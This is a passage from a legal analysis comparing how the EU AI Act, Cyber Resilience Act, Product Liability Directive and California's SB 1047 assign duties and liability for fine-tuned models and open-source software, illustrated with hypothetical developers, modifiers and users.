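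The fixed number was easier to apply because F needed to know only its own compute, not L's. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 3×10^25 is 30 per cent, close to the earlier figure, but for one trained with 10^27 it is 3 per cent. L would therefore have shed responsibility for modified copies more easily as its models grew. A state agency could have revised the compute figure from 2027, but not the $10 million floor. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, stresses this limit in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. At first the floor would have had little effect on its own. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 cost $30 million, and prices would have to fall by two-thirds before the floor excluded anyone who had reached the compute threshold.

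The August amendment also seems to have introduced a mistake. It added the $10 million floor to the definition of a derivative, which then covered a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 was not a derivative. The drafters can hardly have meant this, since cheap modifications are by far the most common and L's duty was supposed to include them. A court might have corrected the error by looking at the bill's purpose, but the wording would have supported L.

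The shutdown requirement raised the same problem of control. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and the early definition of a full shutdown mentioned all copies and derivative models. That alarmed open-source developers, who could not switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The final version covered only training and the models and derivatives the developer controlled. Under that version, L could have published its weights without breaking the law, but it would have had no duty to be able to stop a dangerous copy running on someone else's server.

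Calvin's other reply to open-source developers was that L would be liable only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". L would not be liable if a criminal modified its model but could just as easily have built something equally dangerous from scratch. This limit protects L much less if its model is one of the best available, because few criminals could spend $100 million on training their own.

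### The same run under both rules

Suppose L trained its model with just over 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and F fine-tunes it with 3.2×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. F exceeds SB 1047's threshold of 3×10^25 but falls just short of the EU's 3.33×10^25. If L had instead used 10^25 operations and F 5×10^24, F would exceed the EU threshold, which would then be 3.33×10^24, but SB 1047 would cover neither firm because L's model would be too small.

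| L's training compute | F's fine-tuning compute | EU threshold | Result under the EU guidelines | Result under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^26 | 3.2×10^25 | 3.33×10^25 | F is not a provider of the model | F is a developer |
| Just over 10^26, but F cannot know or estimate it | 3.2×10^25 | 3.33×10^24 | F is a provider for its modification | F is a developer |
| 10^25 | 5×10^24 | 3.33×10^24 | F is a provider for its modification | Neither firm is covered |
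| 10^27 | 4×10^25 | 3.33×10^26 | F is not a provider of the model | F is a developer |

The EU's fallback figures have an odd effect in the second row. F does exactly what it did in the first row, but because L has kept its training compute secret, the threshold falls to a tenth of what it was and F acquires duties. L faces no consequence here for its secrecy. For a model just below the systemic-risk level, the threshold falls much further, from about 3.3×10^24 to 3.33×10^22. A firm planning a large fine-tuning run therefore has good reason to ask for the original model's training compute before it signs a licence.

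The last row matters more as models grow, because the EU test allows F to make larger absolute changes to larger models without becoming a provider. 4×10^25 operations is four times the compute at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch has systemic risk. SB 1047 would have made F responsible, but it would also have released L from responsibility for a model that was still overwhelmingly L's work.

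### Splitting the work to stay below the line

A fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. If F wants to fine-tune the 10^26 model with 3.6×10^25 operations, it could split the work into two runs of 1.8×10^25, each below both thresholds, and do both itself or ask a sister company to do the second.

The August amendments to SB 1047 made it harder to stop people from splitting up fine-tuning to stay under the threshold. They provided that nobody became a developer unless they had personally used the full threshold amount, because a person who downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. Calvin argues that ordinary common-law standards would stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the rule. That is probably right about F and its sister company, whose emails would show the plan, but it does not help where there is no plan. Suppose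 one stranger fine-tunes L's model with 2×10^25 operations and publishes the result, and another adds 2×10^25 more. Neither is a developer, and L can argue that the model is no longer its derivative because it has now had 4×10^25 operations of fine-tuning. On that reading, nobody is responsible for the finished model.

The EU guidelines are better protected against firms splitting a modification into smaller training runs, because the one-third compute threshold is only a proxy for significant change. The Commission could treat two runs as one modification, or look at how far the finished model differs from the original. But a firm that stays just under the threshold therefore cannot be quite sure that it has avoided responsibility.

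High-risk systems can drift in the same way through a series of small updates, and Schnurr's proposals for the Commission's guidelines address this. He would exempt routine updates from the rules on substantial modification, so that firms do not delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. He also suggests checking periodically whether updates that were not substantial individually have added up to a substantial modification. He acknowledges that this check would be a burden. Someone would also have to be responsible for it. If F updates the credit tool four times a year and B keeps adjusting its settings, only a record of both firms' changes would show how far the tool has drifted from the version F assessed. The Act does not clearly require B to tell F about its adjustments.

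Schnurr also wants the guidelines to list typical changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing EU guidance on medical-device software does. He recommends borrowing the method of the draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification in nearly the same words. That method checks whether an update creates risks that the first assessment did not anticipate. General-purpose systems have no such assessment, so he asks the Commission to say when using one in a high-risk area makes it high-risk. His paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, and all three could benefit from lenient treatment of routine updates. Lists of examples would help a small firm like F at least as much, since it has fewer lawyers to interpret "substantial".

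## Exempting open-source software: the Cyber Resilience Act

F built the trading assistant around free libraries, ready-made pieces of code that anyone may copy. Neither F nor L wrote them, and a volunteer, V, maintains one. Suppose F sells the assistant as a program that customers install on their own computers, and attackers use a flaw in V's library to get into C's brokerage account. V wrote the flawed code but earned nothing from it, while F made money from the program without ever looking at V's code.

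The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect their products against cyberattacks. Its drafters also wanted volunteer developers to keep publishing open-source software, and EU legislators took from September 2022 to October 2024 to settle the wording of the open-source exemption.

### Why "commercial activity" decides who is a manufacturer

The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. According to Orrick, it usually doesn't cover software that runs on someone else's server. It does cover a server that F runs if the installed program needs it.

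The manufacturer of such a product must assess its security risks, meet a list of essential requirements, keep technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and affix the CE mark, which shows that the product meets EU rules. It must then keep fixing vulnerabilities for a minimum of five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Since 11 September 2026 it has also had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later.

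A developer who maintains a free software library in the evenings could not meet all the obligations that the Cyber Resilience Act places on manufacturers. The developer is exempt from them only if they are not a manufacturer, which depends on two linked definitions. A manufacturer markets a product under its own name, and a product reaches the market only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". That definition continues "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so giving the library away does not settle whether the developer is a manufacturer.

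The *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general handbook on product law, assesses commercial activity case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. V publishes a new release every month and hopes businesses will use it. On those criteria alone, V might well have been a manufacturer.

### The 2022 proposal and its critics

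The Commission proposed the Act in September 2022. Early versions gave little guidance on what made an activity commercial, according to *EU CRA*, a blog post on the final compromise. *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023), a press release from the think tank OpenForum Europe, describes the resulting fear that, if authorities read "commercial" broadly, every act of publishing or sharing source code could bring legal questions, obligations and the risk of fines. V earns nothing from the library, so even a small risk of a fine would have been a reason to take it offline.

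During the last phase of the negotiations, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains a widely used definition of open source, set out its objections in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*. It blamed the way the Commission or the Parliament had framed the law and doubted that changes to the details would help. It wrote that many policymakers pictured open source as components in the care of bodies such as the Eclipse Foundation, and overlooked hobbyists, researchers and small businesses. People also make money from open source in many ways, so any test of commerciality would suit some business models but not others. Even the Linux Foundation, one of the largest open-source foundations, had no staff to check code for compliance and would have had to set up a new operating unit.

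OSI opposed exempting all open-source software, because companies could then escape the Act by labelling their products open. It asked legislators to exclude everything that happens before software is commercially deployed, and to limit responsibility for the CE mark to those who profited directly from that deployment. Under this rule, F would have had duties, but V and the foundations would not.

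The Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 30 November 2023, with late changes on open source, according to ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act*. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft*, a lawyer's commentary, reproduces the relevant passages of the text as of 20 December. That text kept "commercial activity" as the test but excluded open-source products "not monetised by their manufacturers", protected people who only contribute code, and created the steward category for organisations that sustain projects.

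| Party | 2022 proposal | Text agreed in 2023 | Adopted Act, as the Commission reads it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, a volunteer | Possibly a manufacturer, if publishing counted as commercial | No duties unless V monetises the library | No duties, and a donation link does not change that |
| A foundation that looks after the library | Possibly a manufacturer | Steward | Steward, with no fines |
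| A company that publishes free software and sells support for it | No clear answer | Two passages point in different directions | Not a manufacturer if customers buy support separately, but often a steward |
| F, which builds the library into a paid product | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, which must vet the library and report its flaws to V | The same, with reporting of attacks since September 2026 |

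The agreement gave OSI most of the second half of its request. A company's CE mark does not make V responsible for anything, and hosting code on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. That protects bodies such as the Python Software Foundation, which runs the main index of Python packages. OSI did not get the first half. Legislators kept a test of commerciality and, through the steward category, gave duties to foundations that sell nothing. The lawyer commented on that category in the December text, "Why? How does this advance the purpose the law?"

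### "Not monetised by their manufacturers"

The test appears in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Under Recital 18 of the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), how people developed the software or who financed the work should not count in deciding whether its supply is commercial. The recital adds that financial support from manufacturers, code contributed by them and regular releases do not by themselves make a project commercial, so V's monthly schedule does not do so either.

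The financing rule is particularly useful to F. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a March draft that the final guidance replaced in July, gives the example of a manufacturer that pays an individual developer to add a feature to a free project. If the developer publishes the feature for everyone, neither the payment nor the feature places the project on the market. Without this rule, V would have had to refuse F's money or become a manufacturer, and F would have had to rely on a library nobody was paid to maintain.

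The December 2023 text stated that unmonetised software "is not considered" commercial, and the adopted recital reads "should not be considered". The change probably just reflects the usual style of recitals, which explain articles and cannot override them. V's exemption therefore rests on a recital, while the article it explains expressly includes products supplied free of charge. A court would very likely follow the recital, since nothing else in the Act explains why free software is exempt. V's remaining legal risk is small, though one sentence in an article would have removed it.

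The exemption also leaves nobody responsible for some harms. Suppose V published a complete trading program and C installed it directly. If V does not monetise the program and no organisation supports it, nobody has a duty under the Act to make it secure, and C bears any loss from a security flaw. Legislators chose to leave this gap because closing it would have put a manufacturer's duties on V.

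### Paid support, donations and hosted versions

The Act does not define "monetised", and recital 15's list of signs of commercial activity is hard to reconcile with recital 18. One sign is charging more for technical support than the actual cost of providing it. A company that gives its software away and earns its income from support contracts does this, yet it can argue that it monetises its staff's time and not the software.

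Orrick reports that, under the Commission's final guidance, merely offering support, consultancy or training as a separate purchase does not place the software on the market. In the March draft, a free command-line tool with optional paid consultancy is not placed on the market, but a paid edition of a free operating system that includes technical assistance is, even if an equivalent edition is available free. A company offering the same help for the same code can therefore be a manufacturer if it includes that help in a paid edition, but not if it sells the help separately.

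The company still faces some legal uncertainty, because the guidance does not bind courts and a judge could give more weight to recital 15's wording on support. Under the draft, a consultant who helps a client install free software is not placing it on the market unless the work amounts to a substantial modification, so a consultant who customises the software heavily has to decide when the changes become substantial.

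Two sentences on donations in recital 15 seem to conflict. Under the first, accepting donations that exceed the product's costs is a sign of commercial activity. Under the second, accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not commercial. If V spends €300 a year on hosting and receives €6,000, V's activity looks commercial under the first sentence but may not be under the second. The final guidance resolves most of this conflict. A donation link does not show an intention to profit, even where donations exceed costs, unless the donations are in effect a price for the product or some of its functions. The draft guidance also counted a volunteer's reasonable living expenses among the costs.

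V would become a manufacturer by giving security updates only to donors. The draft would also have made V a manufacturer for giving donors "exclusive advantages that go beyond community perks". A mention on a thank-you page is presumably a community perk, but V would have to guess whether answering donors' questions first in a private channel is one too.

The exemption is harder to apply when a company publishes server software that anyone can install and also sells access to a copy it runs itself, as many do. The hosted copy is generally a service and so outside the Act, but the free download is a product. The company could argue that the download works without the paid service, as the command-line tool works without consultancy. An authority could answer with another example from the draft, a free VPN app whose users can pay for extra servers. The Commission treated that app as on the market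 because it brings in money through another service. If the company relies on the first reading and is wrong, it has been making money through an unassessed product and may face a manufacturer's fines. A cautious company might stop publishing the download to avoid that risk.

### Stewards

A steward is a legal person, "other than a manufacturer", that systematically supports the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures their viability. V is an individual and so cannot be a steward, but the category fits a foundation that runs V's project so that firms like F can build on it.

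Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that they are involved. They may not affix the CE mark. The European Commission confirms that they face no administrative fines, and their duties begin on 11 December 2027. The March draft tied reporting to the kind of help a steward gives. Under that draft, a foundation that only manages a project's brand and collects donations would have nothing to report. One that runs the project's servers would report severe incidents, and one that supplies engineers would also report exploited vulnerabilities.

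Because stewards face no fines, an organisation that wrongly concludes that it is not a steward loses little. Ambiguity about who counts as a steward therefore does less harm than ambiguity about whether an organisation is a steward or a manufacturer, where a mistake brings the full set of duties. An article requires that the steward "ensures" a project's viability, but recital 19 requires only "a main role" in ensuring it. A firm that lends a project one engineer for a few months may be unsure whether that makes it a steward. The Commission's final guidance does not exempt incidental support, according to *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), an assessment by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. Repository operators may be similarly unsure, because recital 20 protects them from being treated as distributors merely for hosting,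 but recital 19 lists hosting source code among the forms of sustained support.

According to the lawyer's commentary, an American charitable foundation that declares for EU purposes that its software is "intended for commercial activities" may lead the US tax authorities to question its charitable status.

Companies can also be stewards. The December 2023 text described stewards as including entities that publish open-source software in a business context, "such as" not-for-profit ones. The adopted text uses "including not-for-profit entities", which makes it clearer that other entities can qualify. Many software companies sell one edition of a program and give away a nearly identical "community" edition. Under the guidance, such a company is the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one.

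Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, an article on a French free-software site, doubts that the law lets a company be the steward of one edition of a program and the manufacturer of another. The English definition of a steward excludes "a manufacturer", which he reads as barring any company that is a manufacturer of anything. The French excludes "le fabricant" (the manufacturer), which seems to mean the manufacturer of the supported product. On that reading, a company could hold both roles for different programs but not for two editions of the same one. All 24 language versions have equal legal force, and Fermigier argues that the Commission has granted in a non-binding document something that neither the English nor the French text provides.

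Fermigier may be overstating the conflict, because the Commission's draft treats the two editions as different products. If a court accepted that, the French wording would be consistent with the guidance, and so would the English if "manufacturer" meant the manufacturer of that product. If a court rejected it, a company that had relied on the guidance for its free edition could not be that edition's steward and might be its manufacturer. Fermigier points out that the Commission can also revise the guidance at any time.

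Not-for-profit organisations get the most generous treatment. The draft's example is a free browser that earns money from search-engine deals. If the publisher must spend all earnings after costs on not-for-profit objectives, the browser is not on the market and the publisher is only a steward. A two-person company with the same browser and deals would be a manufacturer. The recital behind this rule excludes "the development" of software by not-for-profit organisations, but the drafters distinguish development from supply earlier in the same recital. Read literally, the recital could exempt a foundation's development of its browser but treat its supply of the browser as commercial. That reading would defeat much of the exclusion's purpose, so courts will probably avoid it, but the foundation bears the risk that they won't.

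### "Openly shared"

The Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code "is openly shared" and whose licence gives everyone the right to access, use, modify and redistribute it. An open-source licence alone is therefore not enough for any of these rules. Meshed Insights' *The CRA's Impetus To Openness* (2025) describes the open-sharing condition as a deliberate addition that goes beyond OSI's definition. Legislators checked with members of the open-source community that it would have no unintended effects.

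The condition that code be published mainly affects companies that supply it only to paying customers. Suppose a company hires a contractor to write a module and receives it under an open licence, but nobody publishes it. Fermigier, citing the Commission's FAQ, explains that the contractor is a manufacturer if it delivers the module under its own name, and gets none of the relief for open source. The contract can adjust only two of the essential security requirements.

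If the contractor instead adds the module to V's public library and F pays for the work, the payment looks like the financing that authorities should ignore under recital 18. The code, the client and the price could be the same in both cases. Contractors therefore have a good reason to publish, while F has a reason to object if the module contains anything it wants to keep from competitors.

The final guidance loosened the condition somewhat. Code counts as openly shared if it is public either "upstream", in the original project, or "downstream", where others distribute what they have built from it. The Cybersecurity Coalition had asked for this because it feared that ordinary ways of sharing code would not qualify.

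### What F must check

F is responsible for the security of the whole assistant, including V's library, but not for the library's own compliance with the Act. Before building in the library, F must exercise due diligence. Recital 34 suggests checking for a CE mark, looking at the history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases or running extra tests. How much checking F must do depends on the risk. V's library has no CE mark because it is not on the market, so F must rely on the other checks. If F finds a flaw, it must tell V, repair its own product and share any fix it has written.

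F must report the flaw once attackers exploit it, even if F sold the assistant before September 2026. According to Fermigier, the duty arises only if the product contains the vulnerable code and can reach it. The 24 hours start when F becomes "aware", which the Commission interprets as being reasonably certain after an initial assessment. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide, notes that the official reporting platform does not record when a firm became aware of an exploited vulnerability. F therefore needs its own record to show that it reported on time. If F counts as a small enterprise, it faces no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

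F has little guidance on how much checking is enough. As of September 2026 the EU had not formally listed any technical standard that would give products following it a legal presumption of compliance. Nor had the Commission set up the voluntary attestation schemes that the Act allows, under which F or anyone else could pay for an assessment of V's library. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU's Cyber Resilience Act* reports that seven open-source foundations, including Eclipse and Python, have been working on common standards. Those may eventually fill part of the gap.

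Until then, F and every other firm that uses the library will probably send V questions about how it handles security. V has no duty to answer them. F can offer to pay for the answers, check the code itself or replace the library, but V is paid only in the first case.

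## Exempting open-source AI: the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software in general. If V also publishes a free program that ranks résumés, or L publishes a model's weights, the AI Act may apply to them too. If the software then injures someone or destroys their property, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays. All three laws exempt some open-source software, but under different conditions, so V could be exempt under one and liable under another.

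### What Article 2(12) exempts

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. According to a summary by the legal conference EOLE, the exemption does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices, or systems covered by Article 50, which sets transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems.

Article 50 removes a lot of software from the exemption. Even if F published the trading assistant under a free licence, F would have to make sure clients know they are dealing with a machine, because the assistant is a chatbot. Authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

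The systems that remain exempt are minimal-risk ones, such as an open-source spam filter. These face few specific requirements, as law firm Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) notes, so exempting them removes few duties. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited".

V's résumé-ranking program is a harder case, because ranking job applicants is a high-risk use. V does not place the program on the market, since under the Act that requires supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. But the Act's definition of "putting into service" covers supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer" and doesn't mention commercial activity. If an employer downloads V's program and starts using it, V has arguably put it into service, and would owe the full duties of a high-risk provider from December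 2027. V could reply that publishing a program for everyone is not supplying it directly to anyone. The Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted four months after the AI Act, avoids the problem by requiring a commercial activity in its definition of "putting into service".

### From "AI components" to "AI systems"

The European Parliament's 2023 position exempted "AI components" under free licences, except "to the extent" that a provider marketed them as part of a high-risk, prohibited or transparency-regulated system. It did not exempt foundation models, meaning large general models like L's. The word "components" suited open-source developers, who often publish parts rather than finished products. But if F built V's free text-extraction tool into its credit-scoring system, it was unclear whether the exception would apply only to F or also make V responsible for the tool.

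The final text exempts "AI systems", which mostly settles that point. V released a text-extraction tool, not a credit-scoring system, so V does not lose the exemption because of what F builds later.

But the change created new doubts. *An AI Act update* (Hartnett, 2024) reports that the treatment of systems under free licences caused particular confusion after negotiators released their provisional text in January 2024.

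The AI Act doesn't define a free and open-source AI system, and EOLE treats the meaning as uncertain. In particular, it is unclear how much of a system has to be open. Suppose F publishes all the code of its assistant, but the assistant sends every question to a closed model on another company's server. Anyone can copy the code, but it is useless without the closed model. In *Open Source and AI*, the consultancy inno3 finds that the Act's wording reflects a narrow idea of what open source means for AI, which would count against F. But F has a strong incentive to claim the exemption until an authority objects.

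The treatment of paid systems is also unclear. Recital 103 denies the open-source exceptions to "AI components" that someone sells or otherwise monetises. "Components" was the Parliament's term, while Article 2(12) refers to systems and contains no condition about money. A company that charges for a freely licensed system could therefore argue that the recital doesn't apply to it. An authority would answer that a paid system consists of monetised components. The authority's reading seems better, since the legislators probably did not mean to treat a finished product more leniently than its parts, but it depends on a recital that uses "components" where it should use "systems".

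### Lighter duties for open models

General-purpose models have their own exemption. Providers of qualifying open models need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or write documentation for firms that build on the model, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. According to Recital 104, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, releasing a model under a free licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data.

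This relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. If L trained its model with 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the Act presumes such risk, L must still produce the documentation even if it publishes the weights, and must also assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

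The exemption shifts some work to F. If L's model is small enough to qualify, L doesn't have to prepare the usual documentation for F, but it must still publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, including the model's capabilities and limitations. That may be enough for a trading assistant. F needs more for the high-risk credit tool, and L must still write some documentation for it under the written agreement that Article 25 requires.

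### Which licences and payments qualify

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models explain which releases qualify. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it:

- allows only non-commercial or research use
- forbids redistribution
- requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

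Licences may require credit to the original developer, or require that people share modified versions on the same terms.

The guidelines are less consistent about safety restrictions. One paragraph allows no restriction on use except terms about credit and redistribution, but a later one allows proportionate safety terms that restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. L could probably forbid people from using its model to design weapons. If it also forbade unsupervised investment advice, it would have to guess whether the risk of financial loss is serious enough to qualify.

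To be exempt, a model must also not be monetised. Under the guidelines, monetisation includes charging a price, requiring a support contract, and hosting the model only on a website that charges or shows advertisements. It excludes optional support, premium versions with extra features, and transactions between microenterprises. Recital 103 seems stricter on support, since it lists technical support as a way of monetising a component without distinguishing optional from compulsory support. As with the Cyber Resilience Act's guidance, a court could follow the recital instead of the guidelines.

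Another item on the list is "a dual licensing model or a comparable approach that allows free academic use" but charges for commercial or large-scale use. Many software companies use dual licences differently: they let everyone, including businesses, use a program free under a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes, and they sell a second licence without that requirement. Every dual licence counts as monetisation if the words about academic use describe only the "comparable approach", but this kind probably doesn't if they also describe the "dual licensing model".

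### Liability without fault for software

The AI Act's exemptions concern duties to the state. For compensation, C can look to the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It imposes strict liability for defective products, meaning those that lack the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It covers software, whether installed or used online, and treats a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

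The Directive originally applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and kept the old directive for products marketed before that date. Read literally, neither law covered products marketed on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this drafting error in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

The Directive does not cover C's trading loss because it is pure economic loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and destruction of data that is not used for professional purposes. C would have to rely on contract or national fault rules, since the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. A member of the European Parliament discusses this gap in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

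C would have a stronger claim against F if attackers used the flaw in V's library to wipe the family photographs from C's computer. The attackers' role doesn't reduce F's liability, and F can't exclude liability in its terms of sale. F could owe less if C had negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the attack. F would owe nothing for files that C also used for work.

F can't shift liability to V either. Article 2(2) excludes open-source software that is "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity, and under a recital, a manufacturer who builds such software into a product can be liable for the software's defects. Because this exclusion is in an article, it protects V more securely than the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, which is left to a recital. But read literally, the word "or" would also exempt a company that sells copies of a program V wrote as a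 hobby, because the program was developed outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, the Directive should apply to software supplied for a price, and a court would almost certainly follow them.

L's position is less certain. The Directive covers AI systems and other software but excludes information and "the mere source code of software". L could argue that a file of weights is information until someone runs it. If that argument fails and L published the weights commercially, L is the manufacturer of a component, and C could claim the whole loss from either L or F. L would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the design of F's assistant.

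Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after sale while the product is in their control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. L can publish a corrected model but can't change copies others have downloaded. It is unclear whether that counts as an ability to supply updates. If it does, L could be liable for a missing security fix years after release. The recitals excuse a manufacturer whose customer fails to install an update, which would help L once it had published one.

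### Proving the defect

C must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. For a program like F's assistant, this would often be impossible without inside information, so the Directive provides several presumptions, all of which F can try to rebut.

If C presents a plausible claim, the court can order F to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if F refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. Once C has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

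A further presumption applies if, despite disclosure, C faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity. C then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. C doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or prove that its workings made the case difficult. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, so this presumption could apply in many AI cases. However, there is no set threshold for "excessive", so courts will have to decide case by case.

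Because of these rules, a drafter who exempts a publisher from regulatory paperwork may also weaken a victim's claim in a civil case. If F breaks the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, C can use the breach to argue that the assistant was defective. If a company publishes software that is exempt from the Act but still falls under the Directive, C has no breach to cite, and the company may have little documentation to disclose.

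### How far member states have got

The Directive does not apply directly (Covington, 2025), so C needs a national law that implements it. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing it by August, about four months before the deadline. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

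Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which was published on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. In a state that misses the deadline, C would for now have to sue under the older national law, which lacks the new presumptions and under which it was often disputed whether software was a product.

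The Directive generally bars member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but their draft laws still differ. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain, and that the Directive does not expressly allow this. The Directive does allow Finland to keep denying manufacturers the development-risk defence, under which they escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That defence could help AI companies, since unexpected outputs are common. But under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harmful behaviour, so it is unclear how often the defence would work even where it exists.

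### Five releases under three laws

Suppose five publishers each release the same writing assistant under a free licence. It consists of a program that people install on their own computers and a general-purpose model without systemic risk. Article 2(12) doesn't exempt the assistant because it is a chatbot, so the AI Act column shows only which duties apply to the model. The Cyber Resilience Act column follows the Commission's guidance where there is any. The last column assumes that C installs the assistant directly and a defect destroys private files.

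| Release | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act duties for the model | Product Liability Directive | Who bears C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers funded by donations | No duties, unless donations are in effect a price | Lighter duties, or none if the release is not commercial | Probably exempt | C |
| Company selling optional support above cost | Not a manufacturer, but often a steward | Lighter duties | Unclear | C or the company |
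| Dual licence, with the paid version free of the duty to publish changes | Manufacturer of the paid edition, perhaps steward of the free one | Unclear | Liable for the paid edition, unclear for the free one | The company for the paid edition, unclear for the free one |
| No charge, but users must give personal data for advertising | Manufacturer | Full duties | Liable | The company |
| Non-profit foundation | Steward, with no fines | Lighter duties | Exempt in principle | C |

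The company selling support is in the most awkward position, because it could have no duty to meet a manufacturer's security requirements and still have to compensate C for a security flaw. The Commission's guidance on both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act treats optional support as compatible with a free release. The Directive's recitals don't mention support, and its definition of marketing includes products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. Januschewsky, who builds software for a small business, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would be exempt. *Software providers beware*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, reports that the scope of the exemption is still under discussion. If a court decides that the exemption applies, C gets nothing. Until a court rules, the company has to insure against a liability that may not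 exist or stop offering the download.

The three laws also treat personal data differently. Suppose a publisher requires users to send crash reports containing their account names, and uses them only to make the program run on more kinds of computer. Under the Cyber Resilience Act and the Directive, this is not a sign of commercial activity, because both allow personal data that is used only for security, compatibility or interoperability. The AI Act's recital allows the same three purposes, but the Commission's guidelines allow only security. In the Commission's view, a publisher that relied on the other two laws would therefore lose the AI Act's lighter duties for its model, and it could be fined for missing documentation.

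Foundations have a different problem, because the AI Act has no steward category. If several organisations develop and release a model together, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator, which could be a foundation, as the provider. That foundation would be exempt from fines as steward of the program but not as provider of the model. A foundation that only hosts a model someone else uploaded is not its provider. The guidelines also list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, whereas under the other two laws hosting on an open repository is not enough by itself. The volunteers in the first row might therefore need a copyright policy and a training-data summary for a model that counts as non-commercial under the other two laws.

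C is better off if F builds any of the five releases into a paid product, because F is then liable for defects in that release. But F can recover money only from a publisher who is also liable. It bears the whole loss if it uses the volunteers' or the foundation's version, but if it buys the dual-licensed edition it can claim against the company, unless the company is a small enterprise and F agreed to waive that right. The Directive expressly allows such waivers, although Covington found that the German and Slovak drafts left the provision out, in Germany's case because ordinary contract law already permitted them. F's lawyers may therefore prefer the paid edition even if the free one has identical code.

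## Setting the standard of care: the drafts of California's SB 1047

A statute that names a responsible party must also set how careful that party has to be. The drafts of SB 1047 set three different standards between February and August 2024. The drafts, and companies' letters about them, show what each standard would have required of a developer like L and who wanted it changed.

### Seven months of drafts

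Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Legiplex, a legislative tracking site, lists ten amended versions, five in each chamber. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee agreed to the last major changes on 15 August, and they entered the text on 19 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, with eight more votes against than in May even though the requirements had become milder. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

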